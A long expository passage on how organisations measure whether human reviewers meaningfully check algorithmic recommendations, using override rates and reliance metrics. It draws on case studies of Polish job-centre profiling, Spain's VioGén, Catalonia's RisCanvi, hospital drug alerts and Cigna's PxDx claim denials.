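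An experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why both d and f matter. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of trials in which participants handled the advice correctly, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain came from participants accepting more of the right advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), two designs can produce equal accuracy and equal agreement with the AI but differ in how much evidence they lead users to require.

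How readily a reviewer should override an AI depends on which of them is more accurate. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), it is best for the reviewer to lean neither way when the two are about equally accurate, and better to lean towards acceptance when the AI is more accurate.

### Where the count goes wrong

So far the numbers of overrides and errors have been known exactly, but real ones are harder to establish, as an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, illustrates. Judges there decide whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can go free on a signature alone. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in which judges saw the assessment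 for a random selection of cases.

Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when they saw it and 69.9 per cent when they did not. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool, and an acceptance rate can't distinguish that agreement from deference.

The override rate also depends on the denominator, so an accurate report could give any of three figures. Judges who saw the recommendations departed from 24.5 per cent of them overall. They rejected 48 per cent of the recommendations for cash bail (162 of 335) and 11 per cent of those for release on a signature (70 of 613).

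Judges in Dane County could depart from the tool in either direction, but not every system allows this. Suppose the council's model recommends refusing 300 claims and paying 700, and that 60 of the refusals and 40 of the payments are wrong. If caseworkers see only the refusals and make no mistakes, they override 60 of them. The council could truthfully report that its staff overrode 20 per cent of the recommendations they reviewed and caught every error among them. Across all 1,000 recommendations, they overrode 6 per cent and caught 60 per cent of the errors.

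Organisations also differ in what they count as an override. Shahid and colleagues have reviewers of AI drafts mark whether an edit preserves the AI's intention. In their example, an insurance reviewer keeps the AI's coverage decision but adds a missing detail to the explanation. An insurer that counted such edits as overrides would report a higher override rate than one that counted only changed decisions, even if their staff behaved identically.

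Checking whether an override was correct is often harder than counting it. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice, researchers can check court records to see whether the person came back, but if the judge imposes cash bail against its advice, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved without bail. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. In Dane County, it means that the outcome can be observed for the 162 overrides towards release but not for the 70 towards cash bail. Benefits offices have the same difficulty with claimants who accept a refusal.

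The random allocation in Dane County avoids part of the problem. It makes cases with and without the tool alike on average, so the unknown share of people who would have behaved well if released is about the same in both groups. That share cancels out when Ben-Michael and colleagues subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can estimate how much the tool changed judges' error rate without knowing the error rate itself. An office that shows its staff every recommendation can't make this comparison.

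The log can also omit dissent expressed before the recommendation. Ms A's caseworker could have re-entered her three deposits as transfers between her own accounts and run the model again. The model would probably have recommended payment, the caseworker would have accepted, and the log would show agreement. This may have been right, since the original entry was misleading. But someone could also enter false data to get the result they wanted, and the override rate would be just as low.

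Staff have more reason to change the inputs to get a different recommendation where their managers disapprove of overrides. Some local managers in Poland's employment service discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor. To measure this kind of disagreement, an office has to keep the inputs and result of every run and count the cases in which a changed input reversed the recommendation.

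### What a first judgement adds

Suppose Novak entered a first judgement in all 1,000 cases before seeing the recommendation, with these results:

| First judgement | Recommendation | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 810 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 72 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

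Novak initially disagreed with the model in 170 cases and switched to its answer in 102 of them. Researchers use the term *switch fraction* for the share of cases in which people switch, but they divide by different totals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it over all decisions, which gives Novak 10.2 per cent. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it over initial disagreements, which gives 60 per cent. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) likewise records acceptance or rejection only where the advice contradicts the person's own judgement. On that basis, Novak rejected 40 per cent of the advice, though the override rate over all decisions is still 6.8 per cent.

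The switch fraction doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that do:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

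In 90 cases, Novak was wrong at first and the model was right. Novak switched to the model's answer in 72 of them, so relative AI reliance is 72 ÷ 90, or 80 per cent. In another 80 cases, Novak was right at first and the model was wrong. Novak kept the original answer in 50 of them, so relative self-reliance is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5 per cent. A perfect reviewer would score 100 per cent on both.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on themselves. That is reasonable for studying the influence of advice, but it excludes the 20 cases in which Novak and the model made the same mistake. Novak's relative self-reliance is therefore higher than d, which is 50 per cent. A wrongful refusal is the same for the claimant whether or not the caseworker would have refused anyway, so an office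 that wants to know how many errors get through needs d.

The two measures also need to be read together. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then received AI advice and could change their answers. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.87 per cent, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 29.59 per cent, so participants kept their first answer about 70 per cent of the time when the advice was right. Because they kept their answers at almost the same rate in both situations, the results are weak evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong.

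With explanations that highlighted influential words, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87 per cent, a borderline significant increase, and relative self-reliance barely changed, at 69.45 per cent. Participants who saw the explanations kept their first answers against right advice 61 per cent of the time and against wrong advice 69 per cent of the time, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but not much.

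First judgements take time, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many workplaces don't collect them. Reviewers may also become attached to an answer once they have written it down. Schoeffer and colleagues' measure of the quality of reliance, Q, doesn't need first judgements. It compares the final accuracy with the best and worst possible for the reviewer's override rate. Novak scores 0.74 and Reid 0.10. When there are fewer overrides than errors, as here, Q is the share of overrides that are correct. When there are somewhat more overrides than errors, Q equals d instead, so a difference in Q between two offices may partly reflect this change in what Q measures.

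Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) described the field's methods as "still in an early development stage". Five years later, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten used some version of Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Another ten used an older approach that ignores the person's first judgement and counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, including Novak's 20 shared mistakes. The other two classified cases by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited people without relevant expertise, so their scores are a poor standard for professional caseworkers.

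### The figures an organisation would have to publish

The EDPS defines effective oversight by its positive effect on outcomes. To show such an effect, an organisation would have to publish at least the following alongside its override rate:

- The number of recommendations of each kind, such as pay or refuse, with how many a reviewer saw and had the authority to change.
- The number of each kind that reviewers overrode, with separate counts for edits that left the outcome unchanged and for recommendations that changed after someone altered the inputs.
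- The error rate before and after review, from a random sample that includes accepted recommendations. The checkers should decide each case without knowing what the model recommended or what the reviewer did.
- The size of that sample and the number of cases in which the checkers could not establish the right answer.
- How often reviewers agree with recommendations they have not seen, from first judgements or from a random set of cases with the recommendation hidden.

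From the override rate and the two error rates, anyone can recover the missing quantities. Rearranging the two formulas for the override rate and the final error rate gives:

ed = (override rate + e − final error rate) ÷ 2

For Novak, this is (6.8 + 10 − 6.8) ÷ 2 = 5 per cent of all recommendations, which matches the 50 correct overrides. For Reid, it is (6.8 + 10 − 15.4) ÷ 2 = 0.7 per cent, which matches the 7 correct overrides. An organisation can also measure d directly by planting known errors, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) does with programmers who check an AI's work.

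An office with little money could begin by rechecking only its overrides. If more than half are correct, review reduces the number of errors. Novak would pass this test with 74 per cent correct, and Reid would fail with 10 per cent. But this check would miss the errors that caseworkers accepted, and measuring those requires a fairly large sample of accepted recommendations. In a sample of 200, checkers would expect to find about 11 errors for Novak and 20 for Reid. In a sample of 20, they would expect about one and two, which is too few to tell the caseworkers apart.

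## Public offices where staff seldom override

Three public services in Europe are known for very low override rates. Counsellors in Polish job centres changed fewer than 1 per cent of the profiles that software proposed for unemployed people. Spanish police changed about 5 per cent of risk levels for victims of partner violence, and prison staff in Catalonia changed about 3 per cent of risk ratings for prisoners. Such figures could mean that staff rubber-stamp the results, as critics argue, or that the tools are usually right. The most evidence on this question comes from Poland, where a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access to the scoring rules in court, and sociologists in Warsaw gathered material on the system for seven years.

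### How Poland profiled the unemployed

Between May 2014 and June 2019, Polish job centres had to assign a *profile* to everyone who registered as unemployed. The software already held eight facts about the person, such as age, sex and education. A counsellor interviewed the person and answered 16 more questions by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points. The software combined the points into two scores, one for distance from the labour market and one for readiness to work, and compared these with fixed boundaries to propose one of three profiles.

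Profile I was for the few people who seemed to need little help. Profile II covered about two-thirds of the unemployed and gave access to the widest range of training, work experience and subsidised jobs. The remaining third received profile III, which excluded them from most of this help. Few job centres ran any of the special programmes meant for them.

In Poland, counsellors had the final say over an unemployed person's profile. They could accept the proposed profile without explanation but had to give a written reason for replacing it, so Poland had a dissent log but no co-decision records. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a message on the screen also reminded counsellors that the system registered every change, and the labour ministry could inspect the changes. Unemployed people could not appeal against their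 profile, and some didn't know they had one.

The system ended after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, and not a minister, should have specified which personal data it used.

### Where the Polish figure comes from

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, reports an override rate of just under 1 in 100 in its article *Poland*. The exact figure is 0.58 per cent. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), take this figure from a 2014 internal ministry report on counsellors' reasons for changing profiles. The earlier article by two of them cites a 2015 ministry letter for the same figure.

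According to the 2014 report, overrides were also spread unevenly across counsellors and job centres. In the first half-year, 51.7 per cent of counsellors changed no profiles, and 32 per cent of job centres recorded no changes. The 2018 article gives the share of counsellors who had changed at least one profile as 49.3 per cent. The 51.7 and 49.3 per cent figures add up to 101 per cent, so they probably come from slightly different data.

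The figure comes from the launch period, when job centres had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals, so counsellors were busier than they would be later. Sztandar-Sztanderska and her co-authors think overrides probably became more common afterwards, but the share stayed below 4 per cent.

Accurate software could explain the average rate of changes more easily than it could explain the job centres that recorded none, because every office used the same algorithm. If all counsellors had been equally ready to override it, at the average rate of 0.58 per cent, an office that had profiled 1,000 people would have had about a 0.3 per cent chance of recording no changes. Staff at one understaffed office were seeing 60 to 70 people a day, enough to reach 1,000 in about three weeks. Unless many of the offices with no changes had barely started profiling, something local was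 stopping their staff from overriding.

### Silence as proof that the tool worked

In internal reports, the ministry defended the tool on the grounds that staff had not objected en masse and had corrected very few profiles. Profiling tools in other countries usually estimate how likely someone is to stay unemployed for a long time, and their operators can later compare the estimate with what happened. The Polish tool was supposed to measure a person's "employment potential", which nobody can observe directly. It therefore needed a separate test of whether it measured this, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry never carried one out.

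The ministry's analysts already knew that staff avoided making corrections, which undermines that inference. Arguing that counsellors agreed because the profiles were right would also be circular if their agreement is the only evidence that the profiles were right.

In November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage corrections, partly by giving counsellors a list of standard reasons to choose from. It also considered reprogramming the algorithm to predict where counsellors would correct it, though there is no sign in the reports that it did.

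### Why counsellors left the profiles alone

Counsellors had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each of them. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, according to ministry data from that December, and in 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted no more than four minutes. A counsellor who disagreed with the result then had to find time to write a justification. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on human oversight, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

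In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to contradict it. They concluded that the reluctance depended on ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, local managers and working conditions. Counsellors also differed in how they saw their own responsibility for the decision.

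The first author, Sztandar-Sztanderska, later turned these findings into a general framework. *How Context Matters* (2025) argues that earlier research on deference to machines focused on the limits of human cognition and neglected the conditions in which officials work. It groups these conditions into policy, organisational, professional and technological factors.

The Polish evidence is strongest for the organisational and technological factors. The caseloads and short interviews are well documented, and a compulsory text box and a warning message are obvious deterrents to overriding. On policy, the ministry asked for standardised decisions but left the final decision to the counsellor, so staff could reasonably wonder whether it wanted overrides. The role of the professional factor is less clear. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, reports that many counsellors treated the computer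 as the decision-maker, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. That may reflect different ideas of the job, or just different managers.

Some counsellors also had a reason to like the result. Job centres earned bonuses for finding people work, which encouraged them to favour those who were easiest to place. One counsellor told the researchers that profile III was a big plus for her because she did not have to look after the people in it and could give the time to others. A counsellor like this might accept a profile III even after examining it and finding it doubtful. Training in how to question an algorithm would not change that, because she would be neither rubber-stamping the result nor showing automation bias.

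### Changing the answers instead of the profile

Counsellors could also get a different profile by choosing different answers. One question was about what made it hard for the person to find work, and the software listed more than 20 possible reasons. The list left out homelessness and a criminal record, although people often mentioned both, so the counsellor had to pick another reason.

One counsellor interviewed by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explained how she chose questionnaire answers for homeless people. She chose "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-search and self-presentation skills if the problem was personal hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. The person could not object to these choices because counsellors had instructions to keep the questionnaire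 and the list of answers out of sight.

Niklas found that some staff adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected, though staff who merely chose the nearest available answer were not necessarily disagreeing with the algorithm. The 2022 study describes "invisible" ways of working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A counsellor could do this by changing an answer, as Ms A's caseworker could have done by re-entering her deposits. The log then showed no dissent, and the counsellor avoided the warning and having to give a written reason. The true rate of disagreement must therefore have been higher than the official rate, but nobody can calculate from the official figures how much higher.

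Unemployed people altered their answers too. According to Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling of assistance for the unemployed"), once the questionnaire had begun to circulate online, some prepared answers that would put them in profile III. They wanted the job centre to lose interest in them while they kept their registration, which came with free health insurance. Of those who registered in the first half of 2019, 41 per cent named insurance as their main reason.

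These people were not reviewers, so their tactics do not count as dissent. But the tactics made some recommendations wrong in a way that only an attentive counsellor could catch. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile if a person's attitude seemed to contradict their answers.

### Were the Polish profiles usually right?

In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and her colleagues asked one counsellor from each of 190 job centres what counsellors did when the automatic profile seemed wrong.

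| How often the counsellor corrected profiles that seemed wrong | Share of counsellors |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Usually | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Usually not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

So 82 per cent admitted to leaving at least some profiles they believed were wrong. In those cases, agreement does not explain why staff accepted the profiles.

The same answers partly support the ministry, though. If "usually" means three times in four and "usually not" means one in four, these counsellors corrected nearly 60 per cent of the profiles they thought wrong. With an override rate below 4 per cent, they would then have thought fewer than about 7 per cent of all profiles wrong. This estimate is rough because it relies on the counsellors' accounts of their own diligence and leaves out any profile they fixed by changing an answer.

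It also reflects only what counsellors believed, and many had little basis for a belief. In the same survey, 61 per cent said that at least half of their interviews involved situations that the list of answers did not cover. A counsellor who has had to choose the closest available answer, in an interview of about four minutes, may have no clear view of which profile is right.

A change to the scoring gives better evidence of error. The ministry first set the boundaries to put about 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in II and 20 per cent in III, and later aimed for 15, 70 and 15. It estimated that the changes would affect the profiles of more than 10 per cent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people whose circumstances had stayed the same. If each person has one right profile, everyone who moved was misclassified either before or after the change, so at least one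 version of the tool misclassified 5 per cent of people or more. If it was the first version, counsellors who overrode 0.58 per cent of profiles can have caught at most about 12 per cent of its errors.

The ministry surveyed 327 job centres about profiling in 2016. Flaszyńska reports that 44.6 per cent said it did not help them direct support better, and 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed. The most common complaint, from 87.8 per cent, was that the law attached the wrong kinds of help to each profile. This is a criticism of the law more than of the algorithm's accuracy. But a counsellor who thought someone in profile III needed training could have moved them to profile II, and very few did so openly.

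The evidence counts against the ministry's explanation, at least for 2014. Offices differed too much, interviews were too short, and too many counsellors later admitted that they had not changed profiles they doubted. It would have come closer to settling the matter if counsellors with enough time had reassessed a few hundred people without seeing the automatic profile. That test would still have needed a definition of the right profile, which the ministry never properly supplied.

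### VioGén and the risk of repeated violence

Spain's Interior Ministry has run VioGén since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire about the incident, the suspect and her circumstances. The software uses the answers to assign a risk level, and each level comes with set protective measures. For most of the system's history, the levels were unappreciated, low, medium, high and extreme. Officers could raise the level if they thought it was too low, but they could not lower it.

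The 95 per cent figure comes from a 2014 study, which found that officers kept the automatic level in about that share of cases. Officials gave the same figure to Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré of the *New York Times* for their 2024 article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*. The ministry introduced a new version of the questionnaire in 2019, so the 2014 result describes an older tool. It is unclear whether the officials were citing a new count or repeating the old one.

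Officers could only raise the level, so every override in the remaining 5 per cent was an increase. An officer who thought a level too high had to leave it, and the count treated this as agreement. If a woman was already at the extreme level, the officer could not change it at all. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how often police disagreed with VioGén. It better measures how often they thought it had underestimated the danger, which is the more serious error for the woman concerned.

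The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, examined the system in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas had no access to the ministry's internal data, so it worked from public records and interviews, including some with women the police had assessed. It argued that because officers rarely changed the risk level, a tool meant to support their decisions was in practice making them. Officials who spoke to the *New York Times* accepted that VioGén was imperfect but credited it with helping to reduce repeated attacks.

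Both positions could be correct, because a tool can protect women better than unaided police judgement did and still make mistakes that officers ought to catch. Satariano and Toll Pifarré report a judicial review of 98 killings, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. A higher rating might have brought those women more protection. But calculating an error rate would also require the number of women who received the same ratings and came to no further harm. Nor does the count show whether the officer in each case had information at the time that should have led to a higher rating.

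In 2025 the ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which abolished the "unappreciated" level, so every woman in an active case is now rated at low risk or above. Officers therefore no longer decide whether to raise a woman from "unappreciated" to low. That change alone could lower the override rate, so a rate from the new system is not directly comparable with the 5 per cent from 2014.

### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

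Catalonia's prison service has used RisCanvi since 2009. The tool estimates several risks, including that a prisoner will commit another violent crime, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the conditions of a release. In the full version, staff assess the prisoner on 43 factors, and an algorithm uses their answers to rate each risk low, medium or high. Staff can change the ratings, which then inform decisions about leave and parole. Prison boards and judges also take part in those decisions.

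The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the algorithm's risk rating in 3.2 per cent of cases. A board might accept that a prisoner is at high risk and still support a short supervised leave, or accept a low rating and oppose leave for another reason. Measuring how far the algorithm determines who leaves prison would therefore require a separate count of decisions on leave and release.

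RisCanvi's design also makes agreement more likely. Some of its factors are plain facts, such as age at the first offence, but others require judgement, such as a prisoner's attitudes to crime. A psychologist who considers a man dangerous is likely to assess him severely on those factors, and the algorithm will then tend to return a high rating. She may accept it because it reflects the judgements she entered. In that case, a low override rate is neither a sign of rubber-stamping nor independent evidence that the tool is accurate. Staff who disagree with a rating could also revise an answer until the rating looks right, as in the Polish case, but researchers have not documented this with RisCanvi.

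Eticas also audited this tool, again without the cooperation needed for an internal audit, and judged it unreliable in *Automating (In)Justice* (2024). If Eticas is right, it is hard to justify staff agreeing with 97 per cent of the ratings. But a tool that depends on human assessments can also give unreliable ratings because two members of staff assess the same prisoner differently. Better reviewers of the final ratings would not fix that, because the inconsistency would already be in the assessments behind them.

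### Records that could settle the Spanish cases

Both Spanish systems hold data that could test whether staff notice what the software misses. The simplest test is to compare people who got the same automatic result, separating those whose level staff raised from those whose level staff did not change.

Suppose that VioGén rated 1,000 women at medium risk and officers raised 50 of them to high. If 10 of the 50 later suffered another attack, and so did 95 of the other 950, the rates of repeat attack would be 20 and 10 per cent. The officers would have picked out women in greater danger, even though they changed only 5 per cent of the ratings. The difference in danger would probably be larger than the rates suggest, because the women raised to high risk also received more protection. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the officers had no insight or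 that they were right and the extra protection worked.

This comparison would show whether the overrides were sensible, but not how many other recommendations staff should have overridden. Estimating that number would require a blind recheck of a random sample of the cases they left unchanged.

For RisCanvi, researchers could compare reoffending in the same way, though the selective labels problem would limit them to prisoners who leave. The prison service could also have two members of staff assess the same prisoners separately and write down the rating they expect before the algorithm produces one. If their expectations usually matched the algorithm's rating, the 3.2 per cent override rate would seem to reflect real agreement. If they often expected a different rating but accepted the algorithm's anyway, the critics would have a much stronger case than they have from the override rate alone.

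## Reviewing at high volume

Polish counsellors had about five minutes for each unemployed person. Other reviewers may have only seconds. A simple division gives the longest time that a reviewer can have spent on the average case:

seconds per case = hours worked × 3,600 ÷ number of cases

Someone who answers 100 recommendations in an eight-hour day has at most 288 seconds for each. Someone who answers 3,000 has less than ten.

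People under this pressure may choose whichever response takes the least effort. If so, they would override most recommendations when overriding is easier and approve most when approving is easier. Three kinds of work allow a comparison.

| Recommendation | Easiest response | What the other response requires |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a prescription | Override it and keep the prescription | Choosing another drug or dose |
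| Proposed refusal of an insurance claim | Sign the refusal | Examining the claim and finding grounds to pay it |
| AI agent's request to run a command | Approve it | Reading the command and telling the agent what to do instead |

### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If it detects a possible danger, it interrupts with an alert. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

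Doctors usually override warnings that two drugs may interact. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, gives override rates from 49 to 96 per cent across healthcare systems, with a median of 87 per cent. Numerous reports of frequent overrides had already prompted Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) to review the research systematically in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

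Override rates vary between hospitals and types of alert. Doctors at one large hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, or 92.3 per cent, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023). *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) reports that doctors in an emergency department overrode 63.8 per cent of 102,887 medication alerts. Counts like these can be too low, because many doctors who first heeded an alert later ordered the same drug again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) therefore also counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

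Frequent overrides would do no harm if the alerts were wrong, so researchers have checked patients' records to see whether overrides were justified. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) examined warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for people with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2 per cent of them, and the researchers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4 per cent) appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined overrides of interaction alerts in primary care, and the researchers judged 158 of 496 (32 per cent) inappropriate. The most common danger was a sharp fall in blood pressure.

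About seven in ten overrides were therefore mistaken in one study and three in ten in the other. These figures are based on judgements about risk, not counts of patients harmed. They also cover only overrides, so they don't measure how often doctors changed a sound prescription because of a bad alert.

### The reasons doctors enter

Many hospitals ask for a reason when a doctor overrides an alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) found that staff at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7 per cent of overridden alerts. They chose "physician approved override", which states only that an override took place, for another 43.3 per cent. About four in five of the more than four million overrides therefore had no informative reason.

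Staff typed their own text 13,461 times, and 68 per cent of these entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" and "Gjgfh". Some of the readable entries, such as "allowed by doctor", suggest that the person typing had not made the decision.

The entries look better elsewhere. In the primary-care study, prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9 per cent of overrides and "will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9 per cent. In another 15.7 per cent, they said the patient had already tolerated the combination. But they wrote their own explanation in only 18 of the 496 cases. The same three reasons were the most common at the large hospital with the 92.3 per cent override rate.

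The override reason "will monitor" is a promise, and it is little help in judging whether the alert was right. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of 742 overrides (88 per cent), the user likewise promised to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A hospital could check whether users did so, which would be better evidence of a considered override than the reason they chose.

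### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts, especially false ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how, after enough false alarms, clinicians override alerts out of habit and then miss the warnings that could prevent harm.

Some alerts are useless because of their design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists one meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Another interrupted doctors who began checking a patient's home medicines before the pharmacist had finished.

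The kidney study offers some evidence that volume matters. Prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer kidney alerts in three years overrode 70 per cent of them on average, and the 40 prescribers who triggered more overrode 90.5 per cent. But a prescriber could fall into the second group with only seven alerts a year. Even counting alerts of every kind, the system's 1,718 prescribers averaged about 38 each per year, which seems too few to exhaust anyone, though some must have seen far more. Overriding could also cause the higher volume, because a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps the prescription may trigger it again at the next renewal.

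The obvious remedy is to remove alerts of little value. The 2025 review describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later check found 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four useful alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. Alerts fell by 75 per cent, and doctors accepted them more readily.

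That result is encouraging, but acceptance could have risen without any doctor becoming more attentive. Suppose doctors accepted only the four useful alerts both before and after the change. Their acceptance rate would still rise from 8 per cent of the original 48 alerts to a third of the 12 that remained. To show that attention had recovered, the hospital would have to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the redesign.

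Narrowly targeted alerts can have fairly low override rates from the start. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings, issued between 2020 and 2024, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. Of those overrides, 845 were for patients who had taken such painkillers before. Doctors probably reasoned that someone who had tolerated the drug before could do so again. For patients who had not taken them before, doctors overrode about 4 per cent of alerts. Emergency staff, who are usually busy, overrode 3 of 75.

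### Cigna's denials

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023, describes PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a process used by Cigna, one of the largest insurers. PxDx compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. When the codes don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor with a proposed refusal.

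Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which adds up to 100 hours of work. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors.

Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the caseload supports a similar conclusion without it. An internal spreadsheet credited one doctor with 121,000 PxDx cases in January and February 2022, and former Cigna doctors said this figure counted refusals. Over the roughly 40 working days in those months, a doctor who spent eight hours a day on nothing else could have given each claim an average of at most 9.5 seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, the claims would have taken about an hour a day.

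Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation and said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that it applied to about 50 common, low-cost services. Cigna paid correctly coded claims automatically and sent the rest to a doctor for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that PxDx refusals made up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. Cigna also stresses that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with an updated code.

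### Reviewing a case and signing a batch

A doctor who reviews 50 claims individually can decide each one differently, whereas signing them as a batch is a single decision that the software applies to all 50. Either way, the insurer's files could contain 50 refusals under the doctor's name. The recorded times would help distinguish the two, because a doctor can't judge 50 claims separately in the same second.

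Cigna and its former employees disagree about whether each claim receives individual attention. Doctors can receive claims 50 at a time and still consider each one, but one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that clicking through 50 took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

The information a doctor has matters as much as the time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna says that its doctors approved a refusal after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The software had already compared the codes with the policy. A doctor with little other information could catch a faulty match but would rarely find out that a particular patient needed the procedure.

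Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal, so successful appeals could reveal only a small part of any errors.

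### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted that it used PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an algorithm. The patients' case depends more on whether a doctor made the decision than on whether PxDx is an algorithm.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and ended the case for three of the six plaintiffs after finding that their insurance claims had never been reviewed through PxDx. The surviving claims allege that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and broke a California law that allows only a qualified health professional to refuse care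 as medically unnecessary.

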